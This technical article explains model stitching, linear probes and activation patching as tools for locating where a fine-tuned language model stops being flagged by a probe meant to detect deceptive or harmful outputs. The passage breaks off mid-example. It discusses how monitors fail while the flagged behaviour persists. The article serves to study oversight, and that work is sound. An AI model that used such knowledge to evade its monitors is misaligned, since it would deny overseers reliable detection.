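# Using model stitching to find where a fine-tuned model's evasion of a probe is computed

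## Probes, fine-tuned models and the question of depth

Model stitching compares two neural networks by feeding the output of one network's lower layers into the other's upper layers and measuring what the combination does. Developers of language models train small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to flag such things as harmful requests or deceptive answers. After further training of the model, a probe can stop flagging a behaviour that the model still shows. The internal change responsible could be in any of several dozen layers. One proposal is to stitch the original model to the altered one at successive depths, which might show where the change arises.

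Whether stitching can show where the evasion is computed depends on what a layer passes to the next, what a probe measures, and what "where" means in a network whose layers build on earlier ones.

### Blocks and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of transformer blocks then revises these vectors one block at a time. In each block, attention updates each token's vector with information from that token's position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward part (or MLP) then works on each position separately. After the last block, a linear map converts the vector at the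 final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

The blocks add to the vectors and do not overwrite them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of block $l$ in two steps, where $z$ stands for the vectors and Norm for a rescaling:

$$z'_l = z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(z_{l-1}))$$

$$z_l = z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(z'_l))$$

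The running sum, called the residual stream, is the vector at each token position that every block reads from and adds to. Its additive form matters for questions about depth because block 5 can write something into the stream that stays there unused until block 25. A measurement at layer 15 will find it, although block 15 had no part in producing it.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained base model on a smaller, more selective dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to the original, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studies both kinds of fine-tuning. The developers' own fine-tune of OLMo 2 7B,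 an open model, updated all weights on about 940,000 conversations, while Laubrock's runs on the same base model used rank-16 adapters and about 20,000 conversations. Despite their low rank, Laubrock's adapters modified the attention and feed-forward matrices in every block.

Neither method changes the number of blocks or the width of the vectors, so layer 12 of the base model has an obvious counterpart in layer 12 of the fine-tune. The fine-tune also started from the base model's weights.

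### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a property. The recipe in Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, is typical. Tsatsos picks a layer, runs labelled prompts through the model, and records the residual stream after that layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. After putting all coordinates on a common scale, Tsatsos fits a logistic regression. This yields a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and the probe's score for a new activation $x$ is

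$$s = w \cdot x + b.$$

The usual threshold is zero, the score at which the regression's estimated probability of the property is one half.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but this example uses three. Say a probe is meant to flag prompts that the model will answer falsely, and fitting gives $w = (2, -1, 0)$ and $b = -1$. A prompt with the activation $(1.5, 0.5, 0.2)$ scores $3 - 0.5 + 0 - 1 = 1.5$, which gives an estimated probability of 82%. The probe flags it because the score is above zero. A prompt at $(0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$ scores $-0.9$, so the probe doesn't flag it. The third coordinate has a weight of zero, so changing it affects neither score. In general, moving $x$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score.

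Researchers often report a probe's quality as its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC ignores the threshold, so it can mislead in either direction. If fine-tuning lowered every score by 2, the probe above would never fire again, but its AUC would not change. A new threshold would fix this, and an investigator should rule out such a shift before asking which layers compute the evasion.

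### What counts as probe evasion

A fixed probe is trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. A refitted probe is trained anew on the fine-tuned model's activations. Probe evasion means that a fixed probe no longer detects a property in the fine-tuned model, although the behaviour it flagged remains.

Here, "evasion" means that the model still gives false answers but the probe no longer detects them, whatever the purpose or cause. Showing it requires measuring both the probe's output and the model's behavior, because a probe that detects nothing is correct if the false answers have stopped. A fixed probe can also become less accurate after ordinary training, as Duan (2026) found with routine low-rank fine-tunes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* However, Duan's labels describe the prompt (for example, whether it contains personal data) rather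 than the model's behavior, so the results show that probes degrade but do not show evasion in this sense.

What could be going on inside a model that fits the observation? There are three possibilities.

The information may be gone from the probed layer, so that no classifier could use the activations there to separate prompts that draw a false answer from prompts that do not. The behaviour persists, so the network must still distinguish these prompts somewhere. It may do so at other token positions, from which attention in a higher block can retrieve the information needed for the answer.

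The information may instead be present in another direction. In the table, which continues the example, the fine-tuned model's activations for the two kinds of prompt differ only along the third coordinate, where the fixed probe has zero weight. The refitted probe has $w = (0, 0, 2)$ and $b = -3$.

| Model and prompt | Activation | Fixed probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, false answer | (1.5, 0.5, 0.2) | +1.5 | |
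| Base model, true answer | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.9 | |
| Fine-tune, false answer | (0.4, 0.5, 2.4) | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Fine-tune, true answer | (0.4, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.7 | −2.6 |

Finally, the information may be present while later layers use it differently from those of the base model. Laubrock has a clear case of this, although there fine-tuning repaired a behaviour. The task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock measured sensitivity as $d'$, the distance between the scores of true and false statements in units of their spread. Zero is chance, a negative value means that false statements scored higher than true ones, and 4.54 was the maximum for this test. Probes fitted to each version of OLMo 2 and of Apertus, another open model, reached 4.54 before and after fine-tuning. But the models' own answers improved with supervised fine-tuning, from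 0.80 to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 for Apertus.

A change in how the upper layers use the property can stop a probe from detecting it only if the probe is placed above the point where the change begins, because a layer's activations don't depend on the layers above it. Such a change can also accompany one in the lower layers, if the lower layers now write the property along a new direction and the upper layers have adapted to read it there.

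### What a refitted probe can settle

Refitting the probe distinguishes missing information from information that has moved or that later layers use differently. The investigator runs the labelled prompts through the fine-tuned model, fits a new probe at the same layer, and tests it on held-out prompts. If the new probe does about as well as the original did on the base model, the information is still there. If it does no better than chance, the information has probably gone from that layer. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the accuracy that the fixed probes had lost. Ordinary fine-tuning, at least, seems to remove the information only rarely.

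Results from any refitted probe should be checked against a classifier given only the prompt's text. The probe may succeed merely because it picks up the prompt's vocabulary, which enters at the bottom of the network regardless of the fine-tuning. Tsatsos compared probes for harmful requests with a text-only classifier. On prompts written to defeat keyword matching, the probes did clearly better, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 against the classifier's 0.73, but on an independent set the margin shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model.

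A probe's failure is open to doubt for a different reason, which is that a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear network can use. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. In runs where the model found an unusual solution, it answered about 95% of validation problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20% right, so the activations contained information that the probe missed. Ordinary language models end in a linear map, which makes this less likely near the output, but an investigator who gets a null result should still try a nonlinear classifier and other token positions before concluding that the information is gone.

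Even a faultless refitted probe does not run the layers after the one it was fitted on, so it cannot show whether information has merely moved or whether later layers now use it differently. A probe's success at layer 15 also does not show that layer 15 computes the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example of this distinction. A good probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal.

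### Four meanings of "where"

"Where does a fine-tuned model depart from its base model?" can mean at least four different questions, and their answers can differ for the same pair of models.

One question is which weights changed. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's usually shows changes nearly everywhere, for adapters as much as for full fine-tuning. A more selective test copies the fine-tuned weights of a single component into the base model, holds the prompt fixed, and measures how much of the fine-tuned model's internal state this reproduces. Sun and colleagues built their method on this idea because a component that looks important from its activations may only be gathering or amplifying a signal that arose earlier in the model.

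An investigator can also run the same prompt through both models and compare their activations layer by layer. The residual stream carries every difference upward, so a change to block 5 alone will normally alter the activations at every layer above it, including layers whose weights are identical in the two models. How much of a behaviour the altered activations account for also varies. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports that giving an unmodified base model the fine-tuned model's internal states for the prompt was enough to bring out fine-tuned conventions and dispositions, but that capabilities mostly also needed the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer.

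The other two meanings are causal and concern which blocks are sufficient for the effect and which are necessary for it. The standard tool is activation patching, where the experimenter replaces chosen activations in one run with those from another and measures what changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves an activation from the Eiffel Tower run and inserts it into the Colosseum run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the shift. To compare a base model with its fine-tune, the experimenter keeps the prompt the same and moves activations, or whole blocks, from one model to the other. Putting fine-tuned parts into the base model tests whether they are sufficient for the effect, while putting base parts into the fine-tune tests whether the effect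 can survive without the parts they replace.

The tests for sufficiency and necessity often disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. They use logic gates to make the argument, which also applies to blocks. Suppose a probe fails only when blocks 6 and 14 have both changed. Moving either fine-tuned block into the base model then has no effect, so an investigator who tests only for sufficiency, one block at a time, finds neither. Restoring either block to its base version in the fine-tuned model makes the probe work again, so both are necessary. Now suppose a change to either block is enough to make the probe fail. Each is then sufficient but neither is necessary, and an investigator who restores them one at a time concludes that no block matters.

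In real models, the effect of fine-tuned upper layers can depend on the layers below them. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) took five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and replaced the base model's upper layers with the fine-tuned ones. At points where the two models would choose different next tokens, this swap moved the balance towards the fine-tuned model's choice by 0.76 logits on average. Replacing base upper layers with fine-tuned ones above the fine-tuned lower layers moved it by 2.44. Much of what the upper layers had learned worked only on input from the fine-tuned lower layers, so it would be misleading to locate the change in the upper layers alone.

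Stitching exchanges a whole run of blocks, and researchers hold three views of what a successful stitch proves. Some hold that it shows shared function: if one network's upper layers perform well on the output of another's lower layers, then both networks' lower layers do the same job for those upper layers. Others are more sceptical because experimenters usually place a small trained map at the junction. The map can do much of the computation itself, so success with one proves little about the networks on either side. A third view is that this problem does not arise between a model and its own fine-tune, because they descend from the same weights and an experimenter can join them directly, without a trained map.

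## The case that stitching measures shared function

Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights usually perform about equally well but have quite different activations. Neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other, so a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would show large differences even if both networks extracted the same features and stored them in a different order. Stitching instead tests whether one network can do its task with the other's activations.

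A good stitch is evidence of shared function because the map at the junction is too simple to work out the answer itself. If performance stays high, the other network's lower layers must already have extracted what the upper layers need, in nearly the right form. For this task and at this depth, the two sets of lower layers are interchangeable, however different their activations look. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) calls this functional similarity and contrasts it with representational similarity, which scores such as CKA and SVCCA measure by comparing activations without running the later layers on them.

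### The procedure

The experimenter takes two trained networks and picks a layer in each. Call the network that supplies the lower layers the source, $f$, and the network that supplies the upper layers the receiver, $g$. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the source's layers up to and including layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after layer $j$. With a small map $S$, the stitching layer, at the junction, the stitched model is

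$$h = g_{>j} \circ S \circ f_{\le i}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h(x) = g_{>j}\big(S(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

When the two networks have the same architecture, $i$ and $j$ are usually equal. The experimenter freezes every weight in both networks, trains only $S$, and then tests $h$ on held-out inputs.

The benchmark for a stitched model is the receiver running on its own lower layers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) subtract the stitched model's accuracy from the receiver's and call the difference the stitching penalty. Csiszárik's group divides the stitched model's accuracy by the receiver's and calls the result relative accuracy. If the receiver alone gets 92% of test items right and the stitched model gets 90%, the penalty is 2 points and the relative accuracy is 97.8%. The networks are compatible at that junction if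 the stitched model does about as well as the receiver. The penalty can be negative if the source's lower layers are better than the ones they replace.

The penalty is defined for the best map of the permitted kind, but training may not find that map, so a low score may just mean that training got stuck. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers for one pair of networks from 50 random starting points and from 50 that already roughly matched the activations. Some of the random starts ended in poor solutions, while the roughly matched starts did consistently well.

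### Why experimenters keep the stitching layer weak

Most experimenters use an affine map, $S(z) = Mz + b$. In a transformer, the same matrix $M$ and offset $b$ apply at every token position. Convolutional image networks hold their activations as a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, called channels, at each. There the stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies one affine map to the channels at every position. In both cases the map can rotate, rescale, mix or discard coordinates, but it can't compute a nonlinear function or move information between positions, as an attention layer does.

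Networks trained from separate random starts need a stitching layer between them. If one network stores two features as $(a, b)$ and the other stores them as $(b, a)$, passing activations directly from one to the other will fail even though both store the same features. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers for this reason. In its experiments, image classifiers joined without one got over 99% of images wrong on a task with 1,000 categories, which is close to guessing.

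A much stronger stitching layer would create the opposite problem, because the stitch could succeed even if the source contributed nothing. For example, if the source's lower layers passed the input on unchanged, a deep, nonlinear stitching network could learn to do the work of the receiver's lower layers from that input. Retraining the receiver's upper layers carries the same risk. When Bansal and colleagues did this in a 164-layer network, they found that the resulting accuracy could fail to distinguish trained lower layers from random ones.

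To check that their stitching layers were not learning the task, they put the lower layers of an untrained network beneath a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later junctions, but low at the first few layers, so a good stitch there is poor evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. They also tried convolutions spanning 3, 5, 7 or 9 positions instead of 1×1 and found that the size hardly mattered. But the two networks in that test already stitched well with the 1×1 convolution, which left little room for a larger one to help.

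Stitching is also less likely than a linear probe to miss nonlinearly encoded information, because it passes the activations through the receiver's remaining nonlinear layers. This matters most at early layers, where the network has not yet made the categories linearly separable.

### Two ways to train the stitching layer

The more common method, task-loss matching, trains the stitching layer to make the whole stitched model perform well:

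$$\min_{M,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(M f_{\le i}(x) + b),\; y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as cross-entropy and $y$ is the target. Each training input runs through the source's lower layers, the stitching layer and the receiver's upper layers. The error propagates back through the frozen upper layers, and the optimiser adjusts only $M$ and $b$. The target can be the true label, which rewards solving the task, or the receiver's own output probabilities, which reward imitating the receiver. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both, and the results correlated very highly. They trained for 30 passes through the data, by which time performance had always levelled off.

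Direct matching ignores the task. The experimenter runs the same $n$ inputs through both networks and records the activations at the junction as the rows of two matrices, $X_f$ for the source and $X_g$ for the receiver. The stitching layer is then the matrix that brings the first as close as possible to the second:

$$\min_{M}\; \lVert X_f M - X_g \rVert_F^2, \qquad \text{solved by} \qquad M = X_f^{+} X_g,$$

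where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries and $X_f^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X_f$. (Activations are rows here, so $M$ multiplies from the right, and an extra column of ones in $X_f$ supplies the offset.) This is ordinary least-squares regression. It needs no labels and no gradient descent, and the receiver's upper layers play no part until the experimenter tests the result. One can also restrict $M$ to rotations and reflections, which is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, or limit its rank, the number of independent directions it can carry.

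Direct matching and task-loss matching can preserve different parts of the activations. Suppose the receiver's activations vary widely along one direction that its upper layers ignore, and only slightly along another that decides the answer. A stitching layer of rank 1 can carry only one of them. Direct matching keeps the high-variance direction because that removes the most squared error, and accuracy falls to chance, while task-loss matching keeps the direction that decides the answer. Csiszárik's group compared the two methods at ranks 4, 8 and 16 in a small image network, and task-loss matching was clearly better at the same rank. Lenc and Vedaldi had earlier found a similar difference in maps trained to undo a vertical flip of the image inside a network. From the third convolutional layer up, maps trained on the task gave lower classification error, although maps trained on the activations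 reproduced the activations more closely. The choice of method also matters for diagnosis, because a property that a probe flags may well lie along a low-variance direction.

### Stitched image classifiers, 2014 to 2018

Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether separately trained networks really differ or only appear to. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They replaced its lower layers with those of three similar networks, one also trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a collection of scene photographs, and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each stitching layer on ImageNet images with the task loss. The table gives the percentage of test images that each stitched model got wrong. AlexNet alone got 43% wrong.

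| Junction after | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on both | Source trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Layer 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| Layer 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| Layer 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| Layer 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

The source's training data made almost no difference when the networks were stitched after layer 1 or 2, but after layer 5 the Places network did 15 points worse than the other ImageNet network. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers compute a generic code for images and that the fifth is more specific to the task. Even the worst of these stitched models did far better than chance, so the networks retained some compatibility at all three layers.

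The longer journal version, *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2018), distinguishes covering from equivalence. A source network "covers" a receiver at a junction if a simple map turns the source's activations into ones the receiver can use. The two are equivalent only if each covers the other. The last convolutional output of VGG16, a larger and more accurate network than AlexNet, covered AlexNet's and cut the error from 42.5% to 34.9% when stitched into it. But when Lenc and Vedaldi stitched VGG16's layers into ResNet-50, which has a different design, the error stayed above 90% at every junction they tried. They suspected that the mismatch came from ResNet-50's residual connections, which VGG16 lacks. A failed stitch between different architectures may therefore reflect the architectures and not what the networks have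 learned. This problem doesn't arise between a base model and its fine-tune, because they share an architecture.

### Different seeds, training objectives and amounts of data

Bansal's group used stitching to test whether successful networks learn similar features. At one extreme, the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run would produce its own internal features, incompatible with all others. At the other, the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks would learn roughly the same features, and better networks would have better versions of them. If the second scenario is right, lower layers should be interchangeable between good networks, and replacing a worse network's lower layers with those of a better one should improve it.

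Bansal and colleagues first stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks covered six designs, including an image transformer, and were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The penalty was small at every junction, at most about 3 points. The result also held when the two networks trained on separate halves of the data. They call such pairs stitching-connected, and conjecture that ordinary training nearly always produces networks with this property.

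A harder test stitched together networks with different training objectives. The receiver was trained on ImageNet labels in the usual way, and the sources were trained with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO), which learn from unlabelled images and use labels only to fit a simple classifier at the end. The penalty was at most about 5 points. Networks trained on worse labels were compatible over a shorter range of layers. When the source was trained only to tell animals from objects, or with half its labels random, its lower half still worked in a normal CIFAR-10 network about as well as that network's own lower half, but this failed when all the source's labels were random.

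The remaining experiments varied the amount of data, the network's width and the training time. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and lower layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, though not the reverse. The closest case to a base model and its fine-tune was a single network at different stages of training. The researchers stitched its lower layers after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data into its own upper layers from pass 80. The later lower layers fitted the earlier upper layers and improved their performance. More training on the same data therefore did not make the layers incompatible, though fine-tuning usually changes the data and the objective as well.

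Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion for networks with different random starts. They used two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a larger one, Inception V1, on CelebA, a set of face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the small residual network, task-loss matching gave nearly full relative accuracy except after the first layer, where it was about 80%. Direct matching did well at many junctions, but accuracy collapsed at several others. In Inception V1, relative accuracy was at least 98.7% with direct matching and at least 99.8% with task-loss matching.

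They also stitched an ImageNet network into a CelebA network. Relative accuracy fell from 99.8% at the lowest junction to 97.0% at the highest. A high relative accuracy means little without a baseline, and because the CelebA attributes are unbalanced, always guessing the more common answer already gives 87.6%. At the highest junction, the stitched network had therefore lost about a quarter of the receiver's improvement over guessing.

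These experiments all used images. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applies the idea to the residual streams of language models of different sizes from the same family. It pairs each layer of one model with the layer of the other whose activations correlate best with it, then fits an affine map between them by direct matching. Next-token prediction through the stitch was close to the original. The paper takes this as support for a weak form of universality, in which models with the same training data share features across sizes. However, a linear stitch from a smaller model could not recover the full performance of a larger one.

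### Why not just compare the activations?

Similarity scores such as CKA take less compute than stitching, but Bansal and colleagues show that they can change when function doesn't. Appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a set of activations lowers CKA, even though a network that ignored the noise would function exactly as before. The stitching penalty doesn't change, because a stitching layer can drop the useless coordinates. The same group found this problem in the self-supervised networks. On CIFAR-10, CKA between a SimCLR network and a normally trained one ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. A similarity score is also symmetric, so it can show that two sets of activations differ but not that one of them is better. And a penalty of 3 points is easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of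 0.9.

Csiszárik's group showed directly how much CKA and the accuracy of a stitched network can diverge. They stitched a network to itself using a stitching layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy hardly changed. Ordinary stitches between separately trained networks of this type have an average CKA of 0.92. In another experiment, they trained a stitching layer between two separately trained networks on the task, and CKA fell as the stitched model improved.

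Both results support the claim that activations can look different while serving the same function. They also show that a stitching layer trained on the task can score well even when it produces activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets, a point that critics of stitching later emphasized.

### The claim in terms of information

For years the step from a good stitch to shared function rested on intuition. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give it a precise form. They start from the idea that information counts only if some permitted kind of predictor can use it. A strong cipher preserves every bit of a message, but a linear classifier can get nothing from the result. Let $Z_f$ and $Z_g$ be the source's and receiver's activations at the junction, $Y$ the correct answer, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set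 of predictors that consist of the receiver's upper layers, with or without a permitted stitching layer in front. Almudévar and Ortega prove that

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_g \to Y \mid Z_f) = \max\Big(0,\; \min_{S}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(g_{>j} \circ S \circ f_{\le i}\big) - \mathrm{CE}(g)\Big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss. The left side is the information about the answer that the receiver's upper layers can use in their own activations but can't get from the source's. The right side is the stitching penalty, measured as a loss and never less than zero. Training a stitching layer on the task is therefore a way of estimating how much usable information the source lacks.

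The equation applies in only one direction. A zero penalty shows that the source has everything the receiver needs, but the source may have much more. To establish functional similarity, the experimenter must also stitch the other way, with the former receiver's layers at the bottom. Almudévar and Ortega take the worse of the two scores. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, the scores for the two directions often differed substantially.

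Whether stitching finds shared function also depends on which kinds of stitching layer the experimenter allows. A network computes its deep activations from its shallow ones, so a strong enough stitching layer could always map shallow to deep, but it may not be able to map deep back to shallow. With linear stitching layers, Lenc and Vedaldi found the opposite pattern in a network they stitched to itself. Deep activations could usually replace shallow ones, with little loss in performance even though the data went through some layers twice. Shallow activations often failed to replace deep ones, because a linear map could not compute what the skipped layers compute.

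Finally, functional similarity depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two sets of activations that are functionally similar for a detailed task are also similar for any coarser version of it, such as sorting images into 20 broad groups instead of 100 fine ones, but similarity on the coarser task doesn't guarantee similarity on the detailed one. Their proof also assumes a perfect match, which a small average penalty doesn't establish. If the behaviour a probe should flag occurs in 1% of the test inputs, a stitched model could get all of those wrong and lose only one point of accuracy, so an investigator of probe evasion would have to measure the behaviour itself. The proofs are general, but the experiments covered only image classifiers and no transformers, so the size of such effects in language models remains an open question.

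### What a curve of accuracy against depth was taken to show

Repeating the stitch at every layer gives a curve of results. For two networks with $L$ layers each, a junction at depth 0 gives the receiver itself and a junction at depth $L$ gives the source, so the curve runs from the receiver to the source. Bansal's group compare this to a path between the two networks on which every step is a working model.

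Researchers used the shape of the curve to infer where two networks differ. They took a flat curve, such as the one between networks with different random starts, to mean that the networks performed the same function at every depth. They took the rising errors that Lenc and Vedaldi found for the Places network to mean that its lower layers were generic and its upper layers specialised. The curves for a network at different stages of training suggested that the early layers settle first.

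The best evidence for such readings comes from the experiment that varied the amount of training data. Lower layers trained on only 5,000 images did well at the first few junctions, but performance dropped quickly in the middle of the network. Bansal and colleagues inferred from this that the middle layers need the most data. To test the inference, they trained the first three and last three layers of a network on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset of 50,000. The result came within about 2 points of a network trained entirely on the full dataset, as they had predicted from the stitching curve.

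An investigator who stitches a base model to its fine-tune at successive depths would plot evasion instead of accuracy and read the curve the same way. However, each point on the curve reflects all the layers below the junction rather than one layer alone. The experimenter also trains a separate stitching layer for each point, so some of the curve's shape may come from how well that training went.

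### What later work disputes

Few researchers dispute the original stitching measurements, but there is disagreement about what a high score means when the stitching layer was trained on the task. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that such layers can connect distant parts of a network with high accuracy. They attribute this to the stitching layer producing activations unlike any the receiving layers normally get. If they are right, the small penalties in the experiments on seeds and training objectives are weaker evidence of shared function than they seemed.

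Two parts of the case survive this objection. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence that two networks do not share a function, since training could have found any map that worked. They also found that direct matching mostly avoids the problem, and Csiszárik's group had already shown that direct matching often gives good accuracy between networks with different random initializations.

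## The case that a trained stitching layer proves little

Nearly all the stitches that supported the shared-function view joined a layer to its counterpart at the same depth. If a good stitch means two layers do the same job, a layer should stitch well to its counterpart, perhaps also to that layer's neighbours, and badly to the rest. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) checked this by joining layers at every combination of depths.

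### Late layers in place of early ones

Hernandez's group trained 16 small residual networks, ten to eighteen layers deep, on CIFAR-10. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, from every block of the source into every block of the receiver, and trained the stitching layers on the task. A source block stitched well into the receiver at its own relative depth and at every earlier depth, although the group had expected high accuracy only where the two depths roughly matched. The output of a late block, fed in near the bottom of another network, gave an accuracy of about 90%, close to that of the intact networks. Early blocks did not stitch into late positions. Lenc and Vedaldi had seen the same asymmetry inside a single network, and Hernandez's group also found it between networks of 18 and 34 layers. With an untrained network on one side, accuracy was low except at a few junctions near the top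 or bottom, so the stitching layers were not just learning to classify images by themselves.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. In the first, a late block has already computed the image's category, and the stitching layer only has to pass it on in a form that survives the receiver's remaining layers. The score then accurately reflects the information available but is a poor guide to what each layer does, since a late block has almost finished sorting the images and an early one has barely begun. In the second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, training finds an input that makes the receiver give the right answer even though it looks nothing like what the receiving layer normally gets.

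To test the second explanation, they trained another set of stitching layers by direct matching and compared the outputs. If the task-trained layers were hacking the receiver, their outputs should have been several orders of magnitude further from the receiver's normal activations than those of the directly matched layers. The outputs were usually further away, but often not by much, and the group considered the test inconclusive.

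### Coloured digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching more directly by building networks that they knew used different information and checking whether stitching could distinguish them. They started with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and added ten background colours, one for each digit. For example, red and "0" share a label, as do green and "1".

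| Training set | Images | Label follows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digit on its own colour | Both |
| Digit | Digit on a random colour | Shape |
| Colour | Random digit on a colour | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain colour, no digit | Colour |

The receiver was trained on the Digit set, so it can only have learned to use shape. The sources were networks trained on each of the four sets. Smith's group trained and tested the stitching layers on the Correlated images, where either cue gives the right answer. Researchers are usually in the same position, because they have one dataset and don't know which of its regularities each network learned.

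The receiver alone classified 97.8% of the Correlated test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when a source trained on Colour or Colour-Only was stitched in before the first residual block, and it stayed above 97.8% at all five junctions. By the usual criterion, then, a network that ignores shape and one that ignores colour are compatible at every depth tested.

The same experiment casts doubt on using stitching to decide which of two networks has the better lower layers. The Colour-Only source improved the Digit receiver, but the Digit source also raised the Colour-Only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, so by this test each network has better lower layers than the other. Stitching the Digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitching layer itself must have been doing some useful processing.

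The colour networks may have let shape information through without using it. Convolutional layers preserve much of the image even before training. When Smith and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of an untrained 18-layer network, the classifiers recognised 98% of greyscale digits at the first junction and 83% at the last.

### Sources with no digits in them

To exclude such leaks, they trained and tested the stitching layer on plain squares of colour, each labelled with a digit. The source was a Colour-Only network, and the receiver was now a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, with 99.0% accuracy on its own test set. The stitched model reached 100% accuracy at every junction, even though the receiver's upper layers had been trained only to distinguish handwritten shapes.

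The two percentages come from different tests, and telling ten colours apart is much easier than reading handwriting. The 100% therefore does not show that the colour network is a better source than the receiver's own lower layers. An untrained source also reached 100% on the coloured squares, as did the greyscale network's own lower layers. The experiment does show that the upper layers can sort inputs into ten classes, whatever distinguishes the classes.

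Smith's group next replaced the source network with clustered noise. For each of ten classes, they drew a random vector of the size that the receiver expected at the junction, then made thousands of examples by adding a little noise to it. These examples were fully compatible with the Digit receiver.

They also cut a greyscale network in two and stitched it back together with the labels shifted by one, so that the stitched model had to call every 7 an 8. At the later junctions, the stitched model was about as accurate on the shifted labels as the original network was on the true ones, though it lost some accuracy at the early junctions. It could therefore score well while misnaming nearly every digit, even though both halves came from the same network.

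To test whether a weaker stitching layer would avoid these results, Smith's group added a penalty on the size of the layer's weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. With a mild penalty, a colour source still reached at least 99.9% in a digit receiver. Stronger penalties broke many of these stitches, but also those between the colour network and itself, so no setting separated networks that used the same cue from networks that did not.

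### Why class clusters are enough

The noise result follows from some simple geometry. Suppose that the source's activations form $K$ tight clusters, one per class, with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, and that the receiver's upper layers give answer $k$ for any activation close to some point $t_k$. The stitching layer then only has to satisfy

$$M\mu_k + b = t_k \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

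A suitable $M$ and $b$ exist for any choice of targets if the centres are affinely independent, meaning no centre lies in the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Ten random vectors with dozens of coordinates almost always meet this condition. An example that differs from its cluster's centre by $\varepsilon$ lands at $t_k + M\varepsilon$, and the receiver classifies it correctly if $M\varepsilon$ is small enough.

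Take two classes and two coordinates. A colour network puts red images near $(3, 0)$ and green ones near $(0, 3)$. A digit network's upper layers answer "0" near $(1, 1)$ and "1" near $(-1, 1)$. The affine map

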